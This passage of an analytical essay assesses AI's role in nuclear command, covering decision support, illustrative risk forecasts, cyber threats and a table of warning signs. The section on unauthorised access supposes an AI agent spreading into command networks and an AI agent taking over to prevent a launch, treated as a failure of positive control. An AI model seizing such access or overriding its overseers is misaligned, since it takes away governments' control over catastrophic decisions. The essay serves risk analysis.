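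The Federation's memo and Horowitz and colleagues both argue that faster processing of satellite and radar data might give the president more time to decide during an attack. Some participants at the workshop were less sure, because a quick analysis may encourage people to decide quickly, which would cancel out the time saved. They also pointed out that a government can gain time in other ways, such as changing its doctrine, and that they knew of no official process for comparing these with AI. A president who no longer planned to launch before the first warheads landed would gain far more time than any software could provide.

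In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Peters (2026) says that people must never cede the launch decision to a computer. But he wants planners to use AI to predict how an enemy would react. He imagines a model that estimates China's response to an American conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan. It might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent for no response, 10 per cent for a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent for one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several.

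Peters invented those figures to show what a model could offer, but nobody could check whether 10 per cent was right, because such an attack has never happened. The estimate would begin to look clearly too high only after about 30 similar crises without a nuclear strike on Guam. A precise number might still impress a president more than an adviser who admitted not knowing. Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That may be so, but it would be very hard to test whether AI can do this.

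The benefits are most plausible when people have time to check the output, as with the photographs of the Aleksandrovsk. The workshop's participants were likewise less worried about AI that people could check without time pressure than about AI that supported a rapid decision.

### Access that nobody granted

An AI might also gain access to nuclear command without permission, whether acting on its own or used by a hostile state. The age of the American system gives some protection, because much of it is too old to run modern AI, according to participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop. Some suggested physically separating sensitive networks from others so that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could not spread into them.

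The protection that old equipment provides will fade as the United States replaces that equipment. Isolation can protect the system for longer, but only if designers insist on it. The participants expected AI to make hackers more efficient, and according to the Federation's memo, AI inside the command system would give attackers more targets. Tampering could also be harder to notice in a large, opaque AI model.

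Vaddi thinks that scholars may have focused a little too much on cyber weaknesses, given how slowly AI is entering nuclear decision support. McGuire doubts that fake information poses a special problem for nuclear command, and notes that AI can also help detect fakes. Wolfsthal was more worried. In early 2025, when agents could manage only basic tasks, he wrote that the dangers of agents acting outside their design "may be closer than they appear". These are general remarks rather than tests of the equipment, so they are a weak guide to the odds that an AI would hold launch authority.

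An intruder would more plausibly corrupt a warning or cut a communications link than launch a missile, because American crews still compare codes by eye and act in pairs. Isolating systems from outside networks gives less protection against a corrupted warning, because warning systems need outside data to work.

Another suggestion at the workshop was that an AI agent might take over to prevent a launch. Some people might welcome that, but a nuclear state would see it as a failure of positive control. Fear of losing control this way could lead a government to consider pre-delegation or a conditional trigger, as it did with players in wargames.

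### The next ten to twenty years

Most of the reassuring judgements are about the present. The low priority that Scharre and Depp described to War on the Rocks applied only "for the time being". Shanahan saw no plans in 2025 to put AI directly into nuclear command, but still thought it likely to happen over the following decade. He expects the chance to keep growing without agreements or accepted norms against it. None of these statements is a forecast that AI will have launch authority.

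In the longer term, the likelihood of AI holding launch authority may depend most on submarines. If AI could find them by picking faint signals out of ocean noise, the United States would lose its best reason for not hurrying. Vaddi does not think this is close, though he believes even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and would not bet on such large vessels staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. If he is right, that weakens his own argument that the United States has little to gain from automation.

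The chance that at least one state would automate launch also depends on how many states have nuclear weapons. If each of the nine had a 2 per cent chance of building a fully automatic trigger in the next 20 years, and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 17 per cent. It would be lower if the same events drove all their decisions, but never below 2 per cent. Someone could therefore be almost sure that any particular state would not build such a trigger and still doubt that none of them would.

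Several developments would be good reasons to revise these judgements.

| Observation | How it should change the estimate |
|---|---|
| A navy can reliably track missile submarines at sea | A conditional trigger becomes more likely, even in the United States |
| A document or witness describes a launch system that no officer can stop | Full automation becomes more likely in that state and perhaps among its rivals |
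| A president chooses responses in advance for software to carry out | An American Dead Hand becomes more likely |
| A state adds mobile command posts and backup links | A conditional trigger becomes less likely there |
| Warning officers no longer see each sensor's data separately | Harmful influence becomes more likely |
| A government requires staff to label AI-assisted intelligence | Hidden influence becomes less likely |
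| Investigators confirm an intrusion into a nuclear command network | Unauthorised access becomes more likely |

A few years without a mistaken launch by an automated system should change the estimates very little. Even a system with a 1 in 100 chance of launching by mistake each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of going its first decade without doing so, and by then its owners might well have come to trust it.
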